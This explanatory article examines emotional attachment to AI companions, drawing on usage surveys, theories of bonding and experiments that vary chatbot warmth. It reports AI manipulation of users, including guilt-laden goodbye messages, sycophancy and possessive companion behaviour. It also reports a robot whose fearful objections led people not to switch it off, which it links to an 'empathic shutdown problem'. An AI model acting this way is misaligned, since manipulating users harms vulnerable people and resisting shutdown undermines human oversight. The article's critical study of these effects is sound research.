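# Emotional attachment to AI companions: self-esteem, manipulation and misinformation

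## What AI companions are and what is claimed about them

An AI companion is a generative AI product that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell dedicated companion apps, and Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. Many more people use a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which becomes a companion if a user starts confiding in it. Some users call the relationship a friendship. Critics, including bereaved families and state attorneys general in the United States, say these products harm people who grow attached to them, and that the attachment gives companies a way to influence what those people believe and do.

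### The products and how they work

People confided in computers long before generative AI. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions, and some users reported that they felt understood. Replika, from the San Francisco company Luka, came out in November 2017 and had more than 40 million users by 2025. Its free version offers a "friend", and Luka charges for a "partner" or a "spouse". On Character.AI, users write the characters, many modelled on fictional heroes or real people. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) put its audience at more than 20 million people a month.

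Companion apps and general assistants work in much the same way. Each runs on a language model, a program that developers have trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible words, and then trained further to produce replies that people rate highly. The persona comes from written instructions, placed before the conversation, that specify a name, a manner and perhaps a life story. The model keeps nothing from one chat to the next, so a separate memory component stores notes or old messages and inserts the relevant ones into the text that the model processes. A user who mentions a job interview on Monday may therefore be asked about it on Thursday, and may easily take the question as a sign of concern.

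That reading is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or a mind to a machine. Developers can encourage it or hold it back. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relationship-seeking behaviour" for AI behaviour that encourages it. This includes humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, as well as behaviour that builds a relationship, such as the AI gradually "revealing" more about itself or signalling investment in the user.

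The AI companion business relies on subscriptions, so it needs users to keep coming back. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that Character.AI made most of its money in 2025 from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls, and that its revenue was running at about $30 million a year against 20 million monthly users. Even if all of that revenue had come from the plan, only about 250,000 people, a little over 1% of users, could have been paying. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, described its business as unsustainable even without its legal costs. A firm in that position has an obvious motive to make users fond of its product, but its financial accounts cannot show whether it acts on that motive.

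### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship range from a few per cent to a large majority, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Before their experiments began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults recruited to match the census. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use was of general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used products designed for companionship.

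American figures look lower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Ten percent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support. The survey is also consistent with the British finding about products, since 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI.

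*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, gives a much larger figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This broad category included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment (66%). Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely. They make up about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

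Survey estimates for young people vary even more widely. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reported that 33% of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. For American teenagers, Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, cited Pew figures of 12% for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, whereas Kirk and colleagues cite a report of companionship use as high as 70%. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, gave a figure of four in five teenagers, but the headline combines schoolwork with emotional support, so the figure is not comparable with the others.

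*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who sends fifty messages about spreadsheets and one about a divorce would answer yes in a survey about personal use, but only one of their 51 messages would count towards that share. Even a small share can amount to many messages, since *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

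The safest reading is that a minority of adults, larger among the young, have sought comfort or company from AI, and far fewer do so every day. None of these figures measures how many people are attached to an AI.

### Attachment, dependence, self-esteem and well-being

Emotional attachment here means a lasting bond in which a person seeks the AI's closeness or comfort and is distressed to lose it. An example is a woman who tells a chatbot about her day every evening and grieves when an update changes its manner. It is disputed whether this is attachment in the clinical sense, which describes the tie between a child and a parent or between partners. As a measure of attachment, Kirk and colleagues used "separation distress", the sadness that participants reported when each week's conversations ended. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its companion users how they would feel if they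 could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. About 24% would miss it a lot and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up roughly 6% of adult internet users, though missing something a lot is a weaker condition than a lasting bond.

Emotional dependence goes further than attachment, because a dependent person relies on the AI to manage their feelings so much that other relationships or activities suffer, or they find it hard to stop. One example is a student who opens the app after every quarrel, cancels dinner with friends to stay on it, and has deleted it twice only to reinstall it. A widower who enjoys a nightly chat and still sees his family on Sundays may be attached without being dependent. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychology of addiction between liking (the pleasure an experience gives) and wanting (the drive to repeat it). The two usually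 rise and fall together, and the concern begins when wanting persists while liking fades.

Polls often use the word "dependent" for something other than emotional attachment. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of American users of language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers. That is a worry about thinking for oneself.

Self-esteem is a person's overall evaluation of their own worth. Psychologists distinguish its stable level (trait self-esteem) from its level at a given moment (state self-esteem). An accountant who makes an embarrassing mistake may feel worthless that afternoon but still believe that, in general, he is as good as his colleagues. Well-being is how well a person's life feels to them, which researchers measure with scales of mood and life satisfaction, among others. A woman whose father died within the past month may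 sleep badly and enjoy nothing, so her well-being is lower, but think no less of herself. A study that finds users are lonelier or sadder therefore has not shown a change in their self-esteem, though people often write as if it had.

### Persuasion, manipulation and misinformation

Manipulation means influencing someone by deceiving them or exploiting their emotions or weaknesses, instead of by giving them reasons. For example, a relative might respond to every refusal by reminding the person how ill she has been. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. When the deception is intended, it is called disinformation. A chatbot answer that gives the wrong opening hours for a clinic is misinformation.

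Manipulation and misinformation can each occur without the other, and without ordinary persuasion. Suppose a user of a companion app is about to cancel her subscription. The app might show an accurate list of the features she would lose and their cost, which is persuasion by reasons. If she has written that evening that she feels friendless, it might instead show a message that nobody else has written to her all week. Even if true, this message would be manipulative because it exploits her loneliness without giving her a reason to think the app is worth the money. If a model error made the app show the wrong renewal date, the date would be false but not manipulative. A message that her companion will suffer if she leaves would be both false and manipulative.

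A researcher who counts false statements will therefore miss the second message, and one who only measures whether users changed their minds cannot tell the two messages apart. Asking users is not much better. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot, but people can feel manipulated by an honest answer they dislike, and they presumably fail to notice the most effective manipulation.

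### Three claims

In a Pew survey covered by Becker's Behavioral Health in *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of US adults said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the reverse. The Kentucky Attorney General has alleged that Character.AI encourages suicide, isolation and "psychological manipulation". Charges like these combine three claims that can be true or false independently.

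One claim is that people become attached to AI companions, meaning that they form a lasting bond that hurts to lose. A user told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me", which makes it hard to deny that some people do. It is less clear how many do, and why.

Another claim is that the attachment, or the product that fosters it, damages self-esteem. A bond might lower a person's sense of worth by crowding out friends who would have affirmed it, and a product might lower it without any bond, for example through insulting replies. A product might also raise self-esteem for a while through sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users' own accounts are mostly favourable. In the same survey, 73% said they often or sometimes felt confident after interacting with AI, and 14%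 said the same of feeling insecure. But these are passing feelings reported by people who still use the product, and anyone it left feeling worthless may well have stopped.

The last claim is that somebody can exploit attachment to change what people do. When misinformation is the means, this takes three steps after attachment. The user trusts the AI more because she is attached to it, accepts a false claim because she trusts the AI, and acts because she accepts the claim. Any of these steps can fail. Many people love a grandfather but ignore his medical opinions, and a person can believe that a supplement cures insomnia but never buy it. Trust can also exist without attachment, as it does for many people who use a tax calculator. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each step held for half the people who reached it, one in eight attached users would act on the false claim.

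So each link needs its own evidence. Among the companion users whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool and 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in AI's information and advice. Readers cannot tell from these totals whether the same people reported both, or whether the connection produced the trust. The survey also found that 11% had used a chatbot to explore how to vote, but this does not show that any of them voted differently as a result.

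Attachment can also influence what users do without changing what they believe. The message about the suffering companion may keep a subscriber paying even if she does not believe it, because leaving has come to feel cruel. Exploitation does not require malicious intent, either. Bengio and colleagues treat manipulation as a malicious use of AI and put risks to human autonomy in a separate chapter on systemic risks. A companion that its developers have tuned for engagement could belong in either category.

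### What each kind of study can show

A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the condition. Kirk and colleagues assigned participants to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold to very warm, and had one group talk to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Zhao and colleagues had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Designs like these give the best evidence of cause, but researchers can only assign people a warmer chatbot or a period without one. They cannot assign attachment itself. If the warmer chatbot lowered self-esteem, the cause might be the bond or the flattery. Experiments that last a single session can test whether a friendly tone makes a false claim more believable, but they give participants no time to form a bond.

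Surveys can reach people who have been attached to an AI companion for years, which a laboratory experiment cannot reproduce. But they show only association, a statistical link between two measures that does not by itself show which causes which. The Gallup survey that Gault describes found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, and Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led to the AI use, the AI use affected social life, or something else explained both. Following the same people over months shows which change came first. Even then, a break-up in March could lead someone to start using a companion in April and also cause their low mood in May.

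Chat logs, and audits in which researchers pose as users, record the exact words exchanged. They can establish that a product generated a guilt-laden message when someone tried to leave, which no survey could do reliably, but they do not show what the user would have done without that message. Case reports describe one person's experience in detail. They prove that something can happen, sometimes with terrible results, but do not show how often it happens. Many of the best-known cases come from lawsuits, where the account is one side's allegation until a court has tested it.

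## Theories of why people bond with chatbots

ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, is a hard test for any theory of why people bond with chatbots because it offered them so little. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes how the program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a rule for that word, and built a reply from the pieces. If a user typed "My brother ignores me", a rule for "my" could produce "Why do you say your brother ignores you?" When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". People still wanted privacy to confide in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot*. People can therefore start confiding in a chatbot even when the program is simple and no company is trying to make money from them. Keeping them for a year may take more, and the theories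 disagree about what else is needed.

### Social habits

In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people are polite to ordinary computers. Participants who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, much as people give kinder feedback to someone's face. Nass and his colleagues used the name "Computers Are Social Actors" for the idea that people apply social rules to machines. *The Media Equation*, a book by Byron Reeves and Nass, adds that people treat a computer with a female voice differently from one with a male voice, and that a large face on a screen can seem to invade their personal space.

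Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that people respond socially to computers out of habit, not because they anthropomorphise them. On this account, people who have practised politeness since childhood are polite to anything that uses words and takes turns, whether or not they believe it has feelings. If that is right, nearly everyone should respond socially to a chatbot, and labelling it "I am an AI" should change little.

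*Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (Xie and Pentina, 2022), based on interviews with 14 Replika users, offers some support for the idea that people respond socially to chatbots out of habit. Many users felt responsible for the bot's emotional state and comforted it when it apologised for a mistake, although they knew it was a program. But one man, who had spent enough time with two Replikas to raise them to levels 43 and 37, felt no connection to either because they were "merely programs". Habit may explain any civility he showed them, but it cannot explain why other users with the same habits fell in love.

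### Seeing a person in the text

According to theories of anthropomorphism, people treat a chatbot as a person because they half believe it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for this tendency, including an evolutionary one. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, but missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution may have favoured ancestors who were quick to see intentions in things. People can make the same mistake with fluent text, because until recently only humans could produce it. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warn that knowing they are talking to a computer may not stop people from doing it.

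A wish for company may strengthen the tendency to see a chatbot as a person. The psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed in 2007 that people who lack human connection look for it in things. If so, a lonely user should see more of a person in a chatbot than a contented user does, and bond with it more readily.

A survey of 666 Chinese adults by Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, is consistent with part of that prediction. Users who found their AI more human-like also felt that it met more of their psychological needs, such as connection and a sense of being effective, and they scored higher on emotional dependence. Among users who felt their needs were met equally well, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived human-likeness scored about 0.39 standard deviations higher on dependence,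 on average. That link is sizeable, but some of it may arise because both scales included questions about the AI's understanding. The cause could also run the other way, because fondness can make things seem more human.

### Disclosure and feeling heard

Social penetration theory holds that friends grow close by telling each other increasingly personal things. One might admit to a small embarrassment, and the other responds with one of their own. The theory predicts that a user who keeps confiding in a chatbot will feel steadily closer to it.

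Xie and Pentina describe two studies with opposite results. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis recruited people to chat repeatedly with Mitsuku, a web chatbot, and every measure of the relationship fell over time. Marita Skjuve and her colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika and found three stages of growing closeness: exploratory, affective and stable. Replika was the more advanced program, which may partly explain the difference. But Skjuve's interviewees had also chosen Replika themselves and kept using it, whereas Croes and Antheunis's participants used Mitsuku because they were recruited to. People who found Replika dull and soon quit were unlikely to be in Skjuve's study, so her stages may describe only the people for whom it worked.

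A deeper problem for the theory is that a chatbot has no secrets to trade. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, describe the exchange as lopsided because the user discloses and the system responds without any vulnerability of its own. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) includes this in its definition of the bond, which it describes as one-way and non-reciprocal. A persona can, however, produce invented confessions. If trading secrets creates closeness, people should bond faster with a chatbot that "confides" than with an equally attentive one that does not.

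Feeling heard may matter more to users than what they exchange with a chatbot. People feel heard when a message is received with attention, empathy and respect, and *AI Companions Are Filling a Real Void* (2026) reports that Harvard Business School researchers found this to be the main reason talking to an AI companion eased loneliness. A companion can make a user feel heard by using its memory component to bring up Monday's job interview on Thursday. Users should become less attached to a companion that forgets, and the complaints of Xie and Pentina's interviewees fit this prediction. They disliked bland answers and what they called a "short memory", and they noticed when the word "anxiety" triggered scripted self-help advice.

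### Availability and compensation

People may bond with chatbots because, unlike friends, chatbots are available at any hour and don't form opinions of them. According to *AI in Psychotherapy*, constant availability creates a sense of reliability, and personalised answers make users feel known. *Human-AI attachment* adds that the systems meet people's needs without criticising them. If these explanations are right, people who expect to be rejected should be the most drawn to chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a study in which people who worried more about rejection in their human relationships did report more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as human-like.

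Availability alone cannot explain attachment. A diary is always available and never judges, but few people grieve for one as they would for a friend. Availability probably matters because it lets the other mechanisms work at any hour. Users also do not treat chatbots as entirely safe. Many of Xie and Pentina's interviewees shared their feelings with the chatbot but withheld their full names and addresses, because they believed the company might use the information for advertising or pass it on to other users.

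Another explanation, the social compensation theory, holds that people turn to a chatbot to make up for a small or unsatisfying social circle. It predicts that isolated people will use companions more, and that the bond will fade once human company returns. In data from more than 1,000 Character.AI users, Stanford researchers found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship there, according to DIGIT. Xie and Pentina interviewed a man who talked to his Replika at lunch and in the evening because he and his wife worked opposite shifts. Another man's experience fits the second prediction. He had felt intimate with his Replika during the pandemic, but when the restrictions eased he became indifferent and rude to it, and found its replies "annoying" next to those of real people.

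Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) propose that how readily loneliness leads to intimacy with an AI depends on a person's age and how insecure they are in relationships. That would help explain why so many lonely people never use a companion app.

Compensation is hard to test with surveys because it can produce opposite results. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, found that among 612 Chinese users stronger attachment went with less loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 21 papers and found that more chatbot use went with more loneliness. These findings could both be true if loneliness leads people to chatbots and using them relieves it. A survey might then find users lonelier or less lonely than non-users, depending on when they were surveyed.

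### Attachment theory

The most ambitious explanation is attachment theory, which came from the study of infants. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that children are born with a system that keeps them near a protector. A child who feels threatened looks for the caregiver and cries or clings until she responds. Once calm, the child goes back to exploring. Over many such episodes, the child learns how reliable the caregiver is and forms expectations that psychologists call an internal working model. In adults, the same system is thought to operate between close friends and romantic partners. Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that distressed users will turn to the AI, that a comforting reply will make them more likely to return, and that the bond will strengthen each time.

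Psychologists recognise an attachment by four signs: seeking closeness to the other party, using it as a safe haven in distress, relying on it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated from it. Suppose a 34-year-old warehouse worker talks to a companion app every evening on the bus home.

He seems to meet the criterion of seeking closeness, but staying close to an app in his pocket takes no effort, and he may check the football scores just as often. It would be stronger evidence of attachment if he reached for the companion particularly when something had frightened or upset him.

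In attachment theory, a companion app serves as a safe haven if a user turns to it for comfort when distressed and it calms him. For example, a man whose manager has shouted at him might open the app before he calls his sister, and feel calmer afterwards. This wouldn't count if any distraction would have calmed him just as well.

The secure base criterion is harder to meet. A user would meet it if knowing the companion was there gave them the confidence to apply for a better job or join a five-a-side team. If they turned down the team to stay in and chat, they would not meet it and might instead be emotionally dependent.

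Finally, separation distress means missing a particular companion, so an equally pleasant chatbot from another company would not console the user. If the service went down for a week, irritation alone would be weak evidence of this distress, since people also get irritated when they lose a phone charger.

### Whether the bond is attachment

Researchers who apply the theory think that some users already meet the standard. Nine of Xie and Pentina's 14 interviewees said they felt attachment or connection to Replika, four of them deeply. A few kept the app open while they worked, several turned to it when they were anxious or lonely, and some said it had encouraged them to be more open with their friends. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that users show all four marks.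 He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection, a combination human partners rarely offer.

The interviews are weaker support for attachment theory than they appear. Xie and Pentina chose the theory after reading the transcripts, then used the same transcripts to confirm it. They found most of their interviewees among active posters on a Replika forum, and they assessed separation distress by asking people to imagine having to stop using Replika. De Freitas's evidence for closeness-seeking relies partly on the same 14 people.

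Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues are more sceptical. In a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, they checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions. Dolan reports that they concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review did not aim to be exhaustive, and the logs of its original search had not survived, so outsiders cannot fully retrace how the team chose the studies. More importantly, attachment may exist even if these studies do not demonstrate it. A study that did not measure whether users felt braver in the rest of their lives cannot show whether they had a secure base.

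Whether people can be addicted to chatbots is similarly disputed. The strict definition requires a person to lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes users who said that chatbots dominated their thoughts, that they had failed to quit, and that they were distressed without access, all of which match established criteria. But these are self-reports, and the questionnaires are not much more reliable. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of them may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, an office worker who panics when ChatGPT is down on the day of a deadline could score as emotionally dependent.

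Grief is the strongest evidence that attachment to a chatbot is more than habit. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes anger and a sense of loss among Replika users after the app removed erotic role-play, and likens these reactions to withdrawal, though not to a diagnosable condition. One way to tell separation distress from withdrawal is to see whether a substitute helps, since a drinker whose local closes can go to another pub, but a child who has lost his mother is not consoled by just any adult.

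Current evidence clearly shows that some users seek comfort from a companion and suffer when they lose it, but there is little evidence that companions provide a secure base. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new term for a sustained, emotionally invested bond, to avoid calling such relationships either an addiction or harmless. A new term will not settle much unless it leads to predictions. Attachment theory predicts that a caregiver who is sometimes warm and sometimes absent can make a child cling harder, which "habit" and "fondness" do not predict. De Freitas expects a similar effect when companions change abruptly after updates. If users became more preoccupied with a companion as it grew less reliable, that would be good evidence for attachment theory, because people usually drop a habit when it stops being pleasant.

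Researchers have begun to develop the measures needed for such a test. Neuroscience News describes a study from Waseda University in Japan that measured people's need for reassurance from AI and their preference for keeping it at a distance. In that study, 39% of participants saw AI as a stable presence in their lives. That resembles a secure base, but people could also see a good encyclopaedia as a stable presence, so the answer may not indicate attachment.

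### Why products may favour warmth

The theories above concern the user, but a separate argument concerns the supplier, starting with how it trains the model. To make replies more appealing, developers commonly show raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second program to predict those choices, then adjust the model so that its replies score well with that program. Raters judge a reply within minutes of reading it, so the procedure can reward what feels good at the time but can't measure the effects a month later. Suppose a user writes that her sister has stopped calling. One reply only sympathises, while another also suggests that she ring her sister. If raters even slightly prefer the first, the model learns over thousands of such comparisons to leave out the suggestion.

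Maurich Novelli and colleagues trace the apparent empathy of chatbots to training that rewards replies people perceive as warm. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite research showing that even carefully collected preferences from professional raters encourage sycophancy. Some developers have sought users' approval more directly. Xie and Pentina (2022) described Replika as favouring replies that a large share of users had upvoted, and the developers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement.

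Knox and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between wishes. A smoker trying to quit wants a cigarette but also wants not to want one, and a shop that sells him the cigarette serves only the first wish. Similarly, when a user wants comfort tonight and more friends by the summer, a model trained on immediate approval serves only the wish for comfort.

Financial incentives may also encourage attachment, since companion companies depend on users coming back. In Scientific American, the legal researcher Claire Boine said that these companies use techniques known to make technology more addictive. But every reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, so a firm that charges a flat monthly fee profits most from a customer who renews and rarely chats. Such a firm has a motive to make users fond of the product, but not to keep them talking for six hours. Long conversations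 would be more profitable for a firm that sold advertising or charged by the message.

Companies also have reasons to limit their chatbots' warmth. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Ordinary development had made the model too warm, and the company then decided this was bad for the product. Experiments that deliberately vary warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did, can test how much is excessive.

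### Four potentially harmful traits

Knox and colleagues propose a set of hypotheses that covers both users and suppliers. They link causes, such as commercial incentives or short design cycles, to traits of AI companions, and those traits to harms, such as loss of autonomy or damage to other relationships. They define a harm as something that leaves people worse off than they would be with no companion or with a better-designed one. They drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and they present most of the causal links as speculation for others to test. They analyse four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly.

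One theory is that the relationship has no natural endpoint. Human friendships lapse when somebody moves away or has children, but software does not age, and a company has little reason to encourage users to leave. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to her. They suggest that such a user may feel bound by guilt to continue. They concede that the end of a human relationship causes great suffering, so an endless one is not obviously worse. They propose a comparison with companions designed to end the relationship well, like the Tamagotchi virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left.

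The opposite danger is that the company ends the relationship, by closing the product or changing it so much that users feel they have lost someone. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies for them. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees described "post-update blues" after Replika changed and said it no longer recognised him. This is the best documented of the four traits, though the examples show only that some people grieve, not how many or for how long.

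Knox and colleagues call another trait "high attachment anxiety". A companion with this trait acts like an insecure partner, for example by objecting when the user sees friends, whether or not any feeling lies behind the behaviour. Training for engagement could produce this, as could training on fiction about jealous lovers. Users sometimes ask for it too, and Character.AI has offered a character named "possessive boyfriend". The predicted harm is that people will see less of their friends to keep the companion happy. Audits of what apps generate when users say goodbye can help show whether the trait exists, but not whether it leads people to see less of their friends.

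The fourth theory is that companions make users feel protective of them. A user who comforts a chatbot becomes its carer, and De Freitas argues that companions appear both to give care and to need it. Knox and colleagues extend the idea to an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people feel for a system and so refuse to switch it off, even though they believe it is dangerous. In one experiment, researchers asked participants to switch off a small humanoid robot. For some of them, chosen at random, the robot objected fearfully. Those participants left it on more often than the others, and many gave compassion as a reason. They had only just met the robot, so the experiment cannot show how much harder the decision would be after a year of conversations.

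## Randomised experiments on attachment and well-being

Researchers have varied a chatbot's warmth, asked people to add AI conversations to their day, or asked them to give up AI for a while. Chatbots eased loneliness in some experiments, deepened it in others and made no difference in the rest. These results seem to conflict partly because each team compared the chatbot with something different.

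### How to vary an AI's warmth

Researchers can make a chatbot warm by telling it to be warm in its written instructions, but a participant can undo this by asking it to stop acting like a friend. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who made requests of this kind, chatbots that followed written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour. An experiment on warmth would be of little use if participants could change how warm their chatbot was.

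The team used a steering vector instead. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers that adjust the numbers before the model predicts the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

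The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the team added to the model, Llama-3.1-70B. At λ = +1, they added one copy, and the model became warm and confiding. At λ = −1, they subtracted one copy, and it became cold and formal. At λ = 0, they left the model unchanged.

To find the right vector, the researchers used language models to write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A program then adjusted the vector in small steps so that adding it would make the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the other less probable, and subtracting it would do the reverse. The researchers trained 32 vectors this way, for two sizes of model and a range of layers, and chose one that changed the model's manner strongly without making its text less coherent. In a trial run with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly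 with λ.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In automated tests, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the team later used with participants. People given a warmer chatbot therefore also had a more sycophantic one, and the experiment does not separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised the topic: half the participants chose from a menu of emotional and personal subjects, and the other half debated UK policy. Finally, they randomised memory by giving half the chatbots summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started were still taking part on the last day, and dropout did not differ between the versions. Another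 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

### Warmth and attachment

Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those with a warm chatbot (λ above 0) scored 6.04 points higher on this measure of separation distress than those with a cold one (λ below 0). They also felt better understood, by 10.34 points, and by the end of the month they were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious, but those with a warm chatbot moved about 5 points towards thinking that it is.

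Two measures of attachment, separation distress and the wish for future companionship, peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (about λ = 0.5) and were lower at the maximum dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it rose over that period. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. If that trend has continued, developers have been moving towards the dose that produced the most attachment, whether or not they meant to.

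Giving the chatbot a memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed the memory, rating chatbots that had one 83.6 out of 100 for remembering earlier conversations, against 33.0 for those without. They saw chatbots with a memory as slightly more of a friend, but not as more likeable or engaging. This counts against the idea that people bond with a companion mainly because it remembers what they tell it. A warm manner may partly substitute for memory, because participants whose chatbot had no memory thought it remembered more if it was warm.

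People can move a slider without feeling much, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would give up unpaid time to say goodbye to the AI. At the end of the month, they announced that the servers would shut down and let participants either say goodbye or leave immediately, for the same pay. In all, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). Politeness probably explains some of the goodbyes, but it alone would not explain why people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. The moderately warm chatbot received the most goodbyes, but the coldest one received so many that warm and cold versions did not differ overall.

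A more expressive voice, unlike a warmer manner, did not seem to increase emotional dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. Those who typed ended up more dependent than those in either voice group, but dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

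The problem with this comparison is that Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which the voice itself affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.35. Comparing people in each group who spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen typists with fairly ordinary talkers. The keen typists might have become more dependent whichever version they had. Random assignment normally rules out this kind of explanation, but adjusting for a consequence of the treatment makes it possible again.

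### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people kept wanting the AI as they came to like it less. They measured liking after each conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting once a week, using separation distress.

Participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points a session for the warm chatbots and rose by about 0.19 for the cold ones. Participants never found the warm chatbots more helpful. Developers who train models on raters' first impressions will therefore overestimate how much users will like warmth a month later.

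Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, and again the change was faster for warm chatbots. If people had instead felt closer to the AI in other ways, the rise in distress would not be worrying, because attachment also grows in a good friendship as excitement fades.

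The rise in separation distress may not reflect growing desire for the AI. Most of the rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, participants were facing a weekend without the AI, whereas on the fourth they were about to lose it altogether. People can be sadder about losing something for good without wanting it more. The question about seeking AI companionship in future is a better measure of wanting, and answers to it did rise with warmth. But the team asked it only at the start and end of the month, so the answers cannot show whether wanting kept growing while liking fell.

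### One extra person in 23

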